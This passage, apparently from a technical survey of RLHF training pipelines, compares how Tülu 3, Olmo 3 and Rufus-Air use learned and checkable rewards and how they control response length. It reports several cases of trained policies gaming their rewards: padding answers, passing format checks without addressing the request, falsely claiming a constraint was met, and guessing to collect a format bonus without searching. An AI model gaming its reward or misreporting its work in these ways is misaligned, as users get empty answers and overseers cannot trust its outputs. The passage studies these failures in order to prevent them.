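In practice, the fixed reference limits drift less than this calculation implies. The formula assumes that labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a response with a slightly higher score wins only slightly more than half the time. *RLHF Workflow* always marks the top-scoring response as chosen, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 5. Because these labels are deterministic, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and the length of training becomes the main limit on drift.

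Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three epochs against their best reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and stayed fixed throughout. AlpacaEval 2 scores were still rising at the end, but IFEval peaked after half an epoch and GSM8K after one. When they loosened the KL penalty, overall scores fell sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and fell less with the larger one. Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they pushed their model to 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, as its scores on academic benchmarks dropped significantly. They therefore released a version with lower chat scores, after people had read its answers to randomly chosen prompts.

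A weak reward model can be unreliable as early as the first round if the prompts differ from those it was trained on. When Ivison and colleagues trained only on grade-school math prompts, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to as high as 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any other prompts than with UltraFeedback's own.

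More rounds are likely to hurt once chat scores from an LLM judge keep rising while performance on skills with checkable answers starts to fall. This happens sooner with a small reward model, new kinds of prompt or a reference model that changes during training. Collecting new labels is the more lasting remedy. Anthropic and Meta did this for Claude and Llama 2, gathering human preferences on the responses of intermediate models. Open projects can seldom afford that, but an LLM judge could relabel a sample of each round's pairs. The share on which it disagrees with the reward model would give an early warning, and the corrected labels could be used to train the next reward model.

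## Where learned and checkable rewards belong in the pipeline

More rounds of training against the same reward model eventually make a policy worse, and new preference labels cost money. The newer open recipes avoid much of this problem by using learned rewards for less of the training. The Secrets of RLHF and N+ pipelines ran all of their PPO against reward models. Tülu 3 and the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* used DPO for preferences and reinforcement learning for tasks that a program can check. Olmo 3 added code and general chat to its reinforcement learning, and Rufus-Air did not use a reward model until its seventh reinforcement learning stage.

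Overoptimization continued in a different form, because a policy can still exploit whatever a program leaves unchecked.

### What Tülu 3 gained from checkable rewards

In Tülu 3, PPO against a reward model scored slightly below DPO and took far more compute, so Lambert and colleagues decided to use PPO mainly for RLVR. Their RLVR prompts were 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints, 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 7,473 grade-school problems from GSM8K. A response cut off before its end marker earned −10, compared with 0 for a wrong answer.

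The table gives scores after DPO and then after RLVR. The averages cover twelve benchmarks at the two smaller sizes and ten at the largest.

| Model size | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.0 → 43.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 33.5 → 34.5 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| 70B | 62.3 → 63.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 49.6 → 49.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 |
| 405B | 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 49.8 → 51.4 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

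Most of the gains are small and fall mainly on the skills that the checks covered. The exception is MATH at 405 billion parameters, where DPO had lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR raised it to 67.3. A checkable reward can therefore reverse a loss from preference training and raise the score above its earlier level. AlpacaEval did not fall at any size, which suggests that a short RLVR run need not undo the chat gains from DPO. For the smallest model, RLVR took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO.

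The constraint training helped less on a test that the team had kept unseen. The constraints in the RLVR prompts came from IFEval's own list of types, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points on IFEval but only 0.4 on IFEval-OOD, which uses other constraints. In mathematics, by contrast, the score on an unseen benchmark rose from 33.0 to 35.4, more than the 1.7 points gained on MATH. These are single runs, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a policy can learn particular constraints without getting much better at following instructions.

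### Adding a reward model's score to the check

A pipeline could in principle use both signals, giving 10 points for a correct answer and adding a reward model's score for the writing. Lambert and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with six KL coefficients. The correctness reward alone gave better GSM8K scores and steadier average rewards, and they advise against adding the reward model's score.

The paper does not explain the result, but one possible cause is how the two rewards combine on problems the policy already solves every time. The check gives every response to such a problem the same 10 points, so only the reward model's score varies, and training follows it. The 8-billion-parameter DPO model that entered the final RLVR run already solved 84% of GSM8K's test problems, so this would apply to a large share of the prompts. As the policy improves at the task, more of its remaining updates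 come from the learned score.

Tülu 3 kept the reward model in a smaller role, using it to initialize the value model. Errors in the value model can slow learning or make it noisier, but they do not change which answers earn the reward.

Rufus-Air combines the two kinds of signal more safely. Chang and colleagues built 13,000 multi-turn conversations, each with a list of conditions that the last response must meet. Programs check some conditions and an LLM judge checks the rest, and the policy earns a reward only if the response meets all of them. With two program checks and one judged condition, each worth 0 or 1, the reward is

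reward = v₁ · v₂ · j

where v₁ and v₂ are the program checks and j is the judge's verdict. A response that fools the judge still earns nothing if it fails a program check, and it can never earn more than 1. Under the additive reward, a wrong answer can still collect points for its style, and a higher score always pays more.

### Passing the check without answering the question

Lambert and colleagues found that a constraint-trained policy with a KL coefficient of 0.01 overoptimized the check and stopped producing meaningful content. They present responses from a run at 0.1 as not overoptimized, but some of those are still poor answers.

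All five printed examples from the 0.1 run add a different constraint to the same odd request: "Measure the length of the given object in cm. Pen." When the constraint was to write five paragraphs separated by a divider, the policy wrote the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" with dividers and did not mention a pen. When the constraint was to use the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", the policy included both, partly by discussing what "unconnectedly" might mean and noting that the word had little to do with measuring.

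A third constraint requires the letter e to appear 14 times. The policy's response gives the length of a typical pen as about 15 centimeters, followed by a claim that the letter appears 14 times, but it appears 15 times. A program that counts exactly would reject the response, while a judge might accept it by relying on the claim. The same set of examples also includes an empty answer, which a judge would catch better than a program.

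Exact checks differ in how closely they measure what the user wanted. A policy can hardly keep getting the final number right on new math problems without solving them, so checking the answer leaves little to exploit beyond the style of the working. Checking that a response has five paragraphs is a much looser measure, because a policy can pass without addressing the request at all.

### Mixing domains in Olmo 3

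Training on several kinds of prompt at once can limit this problem. Ettinger and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone with training on Olmo 3's mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat, and concluded that the mixture prevents overfitting.

The pen examples suggest that a policy trained only on constraint prompts loses no reward by dropping the content of its answer. Doing the same on chat prompts lowers its reward, because an LLM judge reads the whole response.

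When the two runs are equally long, the mixed run also optimizes the constraint check less, because it spends only part of its updates on constraints. Stopping the single-domain run early might therefore give some of the same protection. Comparing the runs after the same number of constraint prompts, instead of the same number of steps, would separate the two effects.

Ettinger and colleagues released the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which help with such comparisons. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, without SFT or DPO. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general prompts, and one trained on a mixture. The team also removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data, so benchmark gains are less likely to come from memorized answers.

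### Rufus-Air's order of stages

The table gives one target benchmark for each of Rufus-Air's reinforcement learning stages, with the score before and after.

| Stage | What decides the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs check the answer | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Programs run tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and an LLM judge | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
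| General agent | Programs check the final state of a database | Tau2 retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Programs run tests | SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | LLM judge with a known answer | BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for this order. First, the skills go from basic to advanced, so that each stage can build on the last. Second, the rewards go roughly from hardest to easiest to game, so that a policy spends less time training against a reward it can exploit.

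The stages are ordered by how easily a policy can game their rewards, not by whether a program or a model computes them. Instruction following uses an LLM judge, yet it comes before two stages with program checks. Chang and colleagues argue that the judge left little room for gaming because the policy could already do most of what the stage asked, and they saw no serious hacking there. An earlier version of the reward was less robust. It had about ten conditions per prompt, some of them optional, and the policy learned to write long answers that tried to cover them all.

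### The format bonus in the search stage

The clearest case of gaming in Rufus-Air involved a part of the reward that a program could check perfectly. In the search stage, the policy answers questions by searching the web and puts its final answer in a box. An early version of the reward gave a small bonus for producing the box, and the policy learned to collect it by guessing, without using its search tools.

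Guessing can earn more reward than searching for the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, giving any answer earns a bonus of 0.3, one search in eight succeeds, and half of all searches run out of budget before giving an answer. Searching then earns 0.125 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.275 on average, while guessing earns 0.3 even if the guess is always wrong.

Chang and colleagues removed the bonus. In the final design, a response can earn a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls, and one that uses up its budget without answering gets −0.1. With the numbers above, searching now earns 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075 and guessing earns nothing. Broken tool calls also reduce the reward by up to half.

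The rule checks that two tool calls ran, but not that the answer depended on their results, so the policy could make two pointless searches and then answer from memory. Chang and colleagues reduced the incentive to do this by dropping every question that the starting policy answered correctly without tools in at least one of eight attempts, which removed about a quarter of the set. They look for the remaining cases by reading the policy's search histories.

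Other stages avoided the problem by not rewarding format. The coding stage gave no reward for correct formatting because 98% to 100% of responses already had it. The general agent stage dropped a format reward that came with its training environment because the policy no longer needed the protocol the reward taught.

### Does the order itself matter?

Chang and colleagues published no run with the stages reversed. Their only evidence on order is that instruction-following training gained more when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than directly from the SFT model, especially on complex instructions. They give no scores for that comparison, and it doesn't test whether gameable rewards should come late, only whether reasoning helps with instructions.

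The exposure argument for putting the reward-model stage last is also weaker than it appears, because each stage trains only against its own reward and moving a stage to the end does not shorten it. Exposure in Rufus-Air was limited because the last stage was short. It ran for 29 iterations with two weight updates each, or about 58 updates, compared with about 264 in the coding stage.

A reward's position in the pipeline also matters because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, later stages change the same weights and can undo earlier gains. Scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, show how hard such losses are to track.

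| Checkpoint | GPQA |
|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 |
| After reasoning | 73.5 |
| After coding | 67.9 |
| After instruction following | 71.1 and 73.4 (two measurements) |
| After general agent | 76.4 |
| Final model | 75.6 |

Chang and colleagues conclude from the 73.5 and the later 73.4 that the reasoning gains lasted, but note that the coding checkpoint does not fit. Taken literally, its score means that the coding stage erased the whole gain and later stages restored it. The drop of 5.6 points is larger than the roughly 4.2 points that noise could explain in single tests, based on the Olmo 3 team's figures. But the instruction-following checkpoint scored 2.3 points lower in the set of tests that included the coding checkpoint than in the other set. If all the scores in that set were low by a similar amount, the real drop was closer to three points and could be chance.

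Multi-challenge also rose from 55.8 after the instruction-following stage to 65.8 in the final model, although no later stage trained for it directly. SWE-bench Verified fell from 67.8 after the coding agent stage back to 65.6, its starting score. Chang and colleagues did not measure either benchmark after every stage, so the source of these changes is unknown.

If later stages can overwrite earlier ones, running the reward model last preserves everything the policy learns from it, including bad habits, because no further training follows that could remove them. If the reward model ran first, six more stages could overwrite both its gains and its flaws. The strongest reason to run it last is therefore to protect its gains in open-ended writing, which the other rewards don't measure. Running it last does little to prevent gaming, which depends more on the length of the stage and the choice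 of prompts.

### Choosing prompts that the reward model can score

The last stage shows how much the prompts matter. Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three public preference datasets and report three failures:

1. Training on all the prompts in HH-RLHF noticeably damaged other skills, most visibly coding and instruction following.
2. HelpSteer3 has more varied tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring them consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
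3. Prompts about instruction following and tool use did not suit this stage, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met complex constraints.

They give no scores for these runs, so the size of the damage is unclear. The final run went back to HH-RLHF after dropping every example with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate response, which removed about a third of the examples and left 75,815 prompts. It is not obvious why this helped, since training used only the prompts, but examples with broken responses may also tend to have broken or uninformative prompts.

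Choosing a dataset by the reward model's scores on stored responses would have led to the wrong choice. The reward model scored chosen responses above rejected ones by an average of 6.7 points in HelpSteer3, the widest gap of the three datasets, and 4.2 points in HH-RLHF, the narrowest. Like RewardBench scores, these gaps were a poor guide to how useful the reward model would be in training.

With the filtered prompts and a length penalty, the stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts by 5.99 points, from 83.06% to 89.05%, and on its creative writing prompts by 14.41 points. A Skywork reward model supplied the training reward, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the benchmark. The gains are therefore less likely to come from simple exploitation of the reward model, although the two models could still share a bias toward certain styles.

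GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model, wins 60.3% of the creative writing comparisons. After six stages of mostly checkable rewards, Rufus-Air was almost 22 points behind it, and the reward model closed about two-thirds of that gap in the last stage. Chang and colleagues did not test creative writing at earlier checkpoints, so the earlier stages may have eroded this skill or never taught it.

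### Preference training before or after the checks

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 put preference training before the checkable rewards, the opposite order from Rufus-Air. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that starting RLVR from a DPO model usually gave better test scores than starting from the SFT model it was trained from. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also found a DPO start preferable overall.

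These comparisons show that DPO helps, but not that it has to come before RLVR, because the runs that start from the DPO model get an extra stage of training. A fair test would run DPO and RLVR in both orders after SFT, with the same data and the same number of updates.

Stored pairs can prepare a policy for reinforcement learning by showing it solutions it would not find itself. A reward model in the last stage can only score answers the policy already writes, so it is suited to adjusting style and tone after the policy has learned the necessary skills.

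Whether learned rewards belong before or after the checkable stage may depend on how long that stage runs. The chat gains from DPO survived Tülu 3's short runs, but AlpacaEval fell by five points in the much longer Olmo 3.1 run, even though the mixture included chat prompts. Doing DPO first is the better-supported choice when the checkable stage is short. After a long one, a brief final stage against a reward model is a reasonable way to recover open-ended quality, provided that the reward model can score the prompts and someone tests the other skills before and after.

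## Keeping responses from growing longer

Training against a reward model usually makes a policy's answers longer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that policies most commonly raise their scores without improving by exploiting writing style, especially length. Added length is also the easiest form of overoptimization to detect, because measuring it only requires counting tokens, whereas catching invented facts requires a knowledgeable reader.

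Most sources of preference pairs favor longer responses. LLM judges and people both tend to prefer them. In a dataset of users' votes from Chatbot Arena, Chang and colleagues found that chosen responses averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. Pairs built without a judge, by choosing a strong model's response over a weak one's, also favor length because strong models write more. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered delta pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of its judged pairs, it was at least 538 tokens longer.

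### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data. They grouped the responses from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token bands, and compared rewards within each band. Any reward gain within a band comes from something other than length, and the rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer responses.

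They also trained policies without a reward model, using the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. The last two columns show how often simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred each policy's responses to the SFT model's.

| Data | Source of preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Wins, ordinary PPO | Wins, length-only PPO |
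|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Synthetic | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure of 2% is rough because the two policies' response lengths barely overlapped. The share was 15% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer. Stack's share may be higher because its SFT responses were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

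The length-only policies matched ordinary PPO, so the win rates give no evidence that the learned reward models improved responses more than a reward for length alone. But longer text doesn't fully explain the length-only policies' success. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy wrote still longer answers and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target length by writing more descriptive answers.

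The reward models exaggerated the bias toward longer answers in their data. Annotators preferred the longer WebGPT answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet length and reward had a correlation of 0.72 among eight responses to the same prompt. The models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

Later studies found the same growth with newer methods. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO made responses 10% to 40% longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO against a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

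The length preferences of reward models have changed, at least on mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to grade-school problems when one answer is verbose and the other concise. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, apparently the one Rufus-Air used, did better when the correct answer was concise (84.9%) than when it was verbose (71.0%). A model that prefers short solutions to arithmetic problems may still prefer long answers in conversation, where they can look more helpful.

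### Filtering the pairs

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without writing out its reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to other pairs, such as those for mathematics and code.

The team chose the limit by training on datasets with different length cutoffs. They compared the best checkpoint for each cutoff on benchmark scores, response length and how the answers read. The filter made responses substantially shorter and lowered scores on tests where length helps, mainly AIME and MATH. They don't say by how much when they describe this result. In informal reading, they almost always preferred the less wordy model, and they accepted the lower scores.

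The length-controlled model started reinforcement learning with lower scores than a model trained without the filter, but it ended with better results, and its scores rose more steadily. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that at 7 billion parameters, a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response during this stage. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because raising the limit to 16,000 tokens barely changed the scores. Running the unfiltered model with both limits would test it directly.

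Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried balancing their data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, reward still had a 0.62 correlation with length after balancing, and the policy lost to ordinary PPO. Balancing therefore helps when the pairs contain another signal that a reward model can learn, and Stack's technical answers may have provided one.

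Length-normalized DPO keeps long responses from dominating the loss but doesn't change the preference labels, so a policy can still learn that longer answers are preferred. Olmo 3 used this loss and still needed the filter. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* makes DPO's loss less sensitive to length, which shortened responses by 7.8% to 37.9% relative to ordinary DPO and improved chat scores.

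### Penalizing length in the reward

In Rufus-Air's last stage, Chang and colleagues applied a linear length penalty to the reward model's score for over-long responses, but only when the score was positive. One formula that fits their description multiplies a positive score by a factor that falls with length. In this invented example, the factor is 1 up to 100 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 500 tokens, so a 260-token answer keeps 60% of its score. The four responses in the example answer the earlier question about how much flour a recipe needs for 10 people.

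| Response | Tokens | Raw score | Penalty on positive scores only | Penalty on all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 40 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Correct, with baking tips | 260 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong, short | 40 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Wrong, with baking tips | 260 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 |

The reward model favors extra text, so the padded correct answer would score highest of the four if the penalty did not lower its reward below that of the short correct answer. Applying the same factor to negative scores would let a policy that could not solve a problem raise its reward by padding its wrong answer, because 60% of −5.0 is −3.0.

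A penalty that subtracts points would not have this flaw, but exempting negative scores from it could create another. Suppose the penalty takes 2.8 points off a long answer that scored 0.5. The answer would end up at −2.3, below an exempt answer that scored −1.0, so training would favor the answer with the lower original score. Stopping the deduction once the score reaches zero avoids this.

The exemption also leaves some long answers unpenalized, and how many depends on where the reward model's scores are centered. Chang and colleagues took the prompts for this stage from HH-RLHF, whose chosen responses scored −4.23 on average and whose rejected responses scored −8.41. If the policy's answers scored in that range, the penalty would seldom apply. Chang and colleagues report no matched run without the penalty, so its effect on length and quality is uncertain.

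Their reasoning stage used a different penalty, which compared each response with the shortest correct one in its group of 16. Responses no longer than that lost nothing, and for longer ones the deduction grew linearly up to a cap at the maximum length. The penalty adapts to difficulty, so a problem whose shortest correct solution takes 10,000 tokens allows longer responses than one whose shortest takes 500. It requires a reliable check of correctness, which open-ended chat lacks.

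*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* applies group-based reward rescaling to chat. In its Qwen3-8B run, the average response on Arena-Hard grew by only seven tokens, to 1,178, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Responses first grew longer during training, then shrank once quality had stabilized.

### Penalties that move the problem elsewhere

Penalizing length can introduce new faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, using four seeds each for λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened responses, but the policy also began to sound more confident, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. With no penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed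 at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlated features in the reward model. If the model favors both long and confident answers, penalizing length makes confidence the easier way to raise the score. Their penalty was severe (a 300-token answer lost 12 points at λ = 4), so a milder one might do less harm. The result still matters for Rufus-Air because its reward model belongs to the same Skywork series and its benchmarks do not measure how confident an answer sounds.

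A stronger KL penalty is a less targeted alternative. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the coefficient, average length on WebGPT fell from 230 to 120 tokens, but the policy lost to ordinary PPO in 55% of comparisons. On RLCD, length did not fall. Adding a direct length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, further evidence that PPO had depended heavily on length.

### Responses that never end

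A policy that keeps writing eventually reaches the length limit, and its response stops without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The usual remedy, which Ivison and colleagues call the EOS trick, is to give these responses a large negative reward such as −10. Tülu 3 used −10 in both its reward model runs and its RLVR runs.

The deduction can also discourage useful work near the length limit. Suppose that, under Tülu 3's RLVR rewards (10 if correct, 0 if wrong), a careful method finishes within the limit on 80% of attempts and is right in 70% of those. The deduction lowers its average reward from 5.6 to 3.6, below the 4 earned by a quick method that always finishes and is right 40% of the time. The limit therefore has to be long enough for the hardest problems worth learning. The deduction doesn't discourage padding in responses that finish within the limit.

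With a learned reward, the size of the deduction depends on the scale of the scores. A reward of −10 is 27 points below the average chosen response in the Arena data that Chang and colleagues scored, but less than two points below the average rejected response in HH-RLHF. Huang and colleagues could use just −1 because they centered their scores first.

Some pipelines leave unfinished responses out of the loss, so the policy isn't penalized for failing to finish. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the share of responses cut off at 30,000 tokens grew from about 3% to between 15% and 20%. In the coding stage, between 11% and 28% reached the limit until Chang and colleagues doubled it to 128,000 tokens, after which fewer than 0.1% did. Ettinger and colleagues first left unfinished responses out of the loss in their RL-Zero runs, then put them back. Leaving them out had made responses longer on average,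 and the varying number of usable examples had made training less stable.

### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

If a benchmark's judge also favors long answers, a model can raise its score just by writing longer ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this statistically. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction when that difference is zero.

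AlpacaEval's length correction uses a regression to estimate how much of a model's win rate comes from longer answers. For example, a model that wins 70% of comparisons has log-odds of 0.85. If longer answers account for 0.45 of that, the remaining 0.40 corresponds to a win rate of 60%. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. The AlpacaEval scores for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 include it, but Zephyr's 2023 scores predate it, so part of Zephyr's gain from longer DPO training may reflect longer answers.

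The corrected score can still be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for answers of different lengths. The correction also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's longer answers are better, the regression may attribute some of that quality to length and remove it from the score.

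Scoring against a checklist has a similar weakness, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. The paper therefore also reports length-adjusted scores, but as a sensitivity analysis, because they don't entirely remove the effect of length.

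### Telling useful length from padding

Longer answers do help with reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues found that AIME and MATH scores increase with response length, so when two checkpoints tied, they gave more weight to benchmarks that do not reward extra length. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), a bonus for longer responses led to more detailed reasoning and better results. The bonus offset the tendency of PPO's KL penalty to discourage long responses, which arises because the penalty adds up over tokens. If the penalty averages 0.001 per token, a 500-token solution loses 0.5 points and a 5,000-token one loses 5, whether or not the extra steps were needed.

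*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that for a given model and question, tokens beyond the number needed to answer do not help. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) samples many responses per question but trains only on those with the most reward per token. This removed between 71% and 85% of the excess length on four mathematics and science benchmarks, with small drops in accuracy that were not statistically significant. Most of the extra text was evidently unnecessary, even though the rewards checked correctness.

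When a program can check correctness, the most direct test is to shorten answers and measure what is lost. For open-ended answers, Singhal's comparison within length bands can show whether a policy improved at a given length. A policy trained only to reach a target length also gives a baseline that a reward model should beat. Both tests still need a trustworthy measure of quality. People could provide one by comparing the full and shortened versions of the same answer in random order, with the facts checked separately.

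A remedy for padding needs to be tested on the trained policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a penalty that removed a bias from one that shifted it to another feature or overcorrected. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed included the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. They recommend measuring length, expressed confidence, sycophancy and correctness after optimization.

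## Monitoring a run and choosing a checkpoint

The length, confidence and correctness of responses can all change partway through a run, so a team that tests only the final policy may miss a better one from an earlier step. In most pipelines, teams save checkpoints at intervals and choose among them afterward.

### Warning signs during training

Zheng and colleagues looked for measurements that would reveal the collapse of their plain PPO run, which was not visible in its reward or loss. They settled on response length, perplexity, and KL divergence from the SFT model, all of which shifted sharply as the policy collapsed.

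The distribution of reward scores on a validation sample also stayed the same while training was stable, but developed a long tail of very high scores after the collapse. An average can hide this tail. If 100 responses score 1.0 each and five of them later score 9.0, the mean rises by 40% but the median does not change. Zheng and colleagues argue that prompts differ in how much reward they can yield, so the best policy should appear before the collapse.

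Zheng and colleagues found that length and perplexity moved in much the same way early in training in every variant they tried, including the stable ones, so an early change does not predict a collapse. They also found it hard to tell apart two policies of similar ability using these signals. The signals are good for catching serious failures quickly, but a stable run can still end in a mediocre policy.

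A length curve also needs to be split by outcome. In Rufus-Air's search stage, the number of tool calls per question fell and then rose again. Chang and colleagues found in the logs that the policy had learned to make long searches succeed more often. Searches with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%. Without the success rates, the rise in tool calls could look like wasted effort.

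### Held-out prompts scored by the same reward model

During Rufus-Air's final stage, Chang and colleagues scored the policy every five iterations on Arena-Hard prompts, which were not in the training set. The scores came from the same Skywork reward model that supplied the training reward.

Scoring the policy on new prompts can detect tricks specific to its training prompts, because the score on new prompts would stop rising, but it misses errors that the reward model makes on every prompt. If the reward model overrates bulleted lists, a policy that adds them everywhere will score higher on both training and new prompts. In Gao's experiments, too, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward had begun to fall.

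Chang and colleagues report win rates from their independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4, only for the policy at the start of the stage and the shipped checkpoint, from iteration 29, so we can't tell from them whether an earlier or later checkpoint was better. Running Claude on several checkpoints would have shown whether and where its verdicts diverged from the Skywork score.

### Safety and chat losses behind a rising average

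The average of Tülu 3's twelve development benchmarks rose at every stage for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 60.1 after SFT to 64.4 after DPO and 64.8 after RLVR. The safety score, one of the twelve, fell at both steps. Lambert and colleagues break it down by test:

| Safety test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
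| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

More than half of the decline comes from Do-Anything-Now, a test of 300 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Two rounds of averaging make the loss look smaller. A 26-point fall on that test lowers the safety score by about 4 points, and the whole 7.6-point fall in safety lowers the average of twelve scores by only 0.6.

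XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and its rising score suggests the policy refused fewer of them, which may be a welcome part of the change. DPO lowered the safety average at all three model sizes, so that loss is unlikely to be chance. RLVR lowered the average at 8 and 70 billion parameters but raised it from 85.5 to 86.7 at 405 billion.

Olmo 3 shows a different pattern. The first row below is the unweighted average of the 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

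| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3 (750 RL steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 RL steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

By the end of the longer run, the model had lost the entire 9.5-point gain in chat from DPO. It had also lost six points on PopQA, far more than test noise would explain. Safety improved, whereas it had declined in the smaller Tülu 3 models. Olmo 3.1 Instruct fell further on AlpacaEval, from 69.7 to 59.8.

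A long run does not always lower chat quality. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval score rose from 50.6 after DPO to 52.1 after reinforcement learning, even though its run passed 1,375 steps. Why the two sizes differ is unknown.

The Olmo 3 team published checkpoints from within its runs, so outsiders can look for the point at which a behavior changed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, from SFT to the final release, on the same 76 tasks. The tasks test for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as resources or control because they help with almost any goal. The same method would also work for behaviors that neither team includes in its average, such as sycophancy, which rose during Olmo 3's DPO stage.

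### Reading the answers

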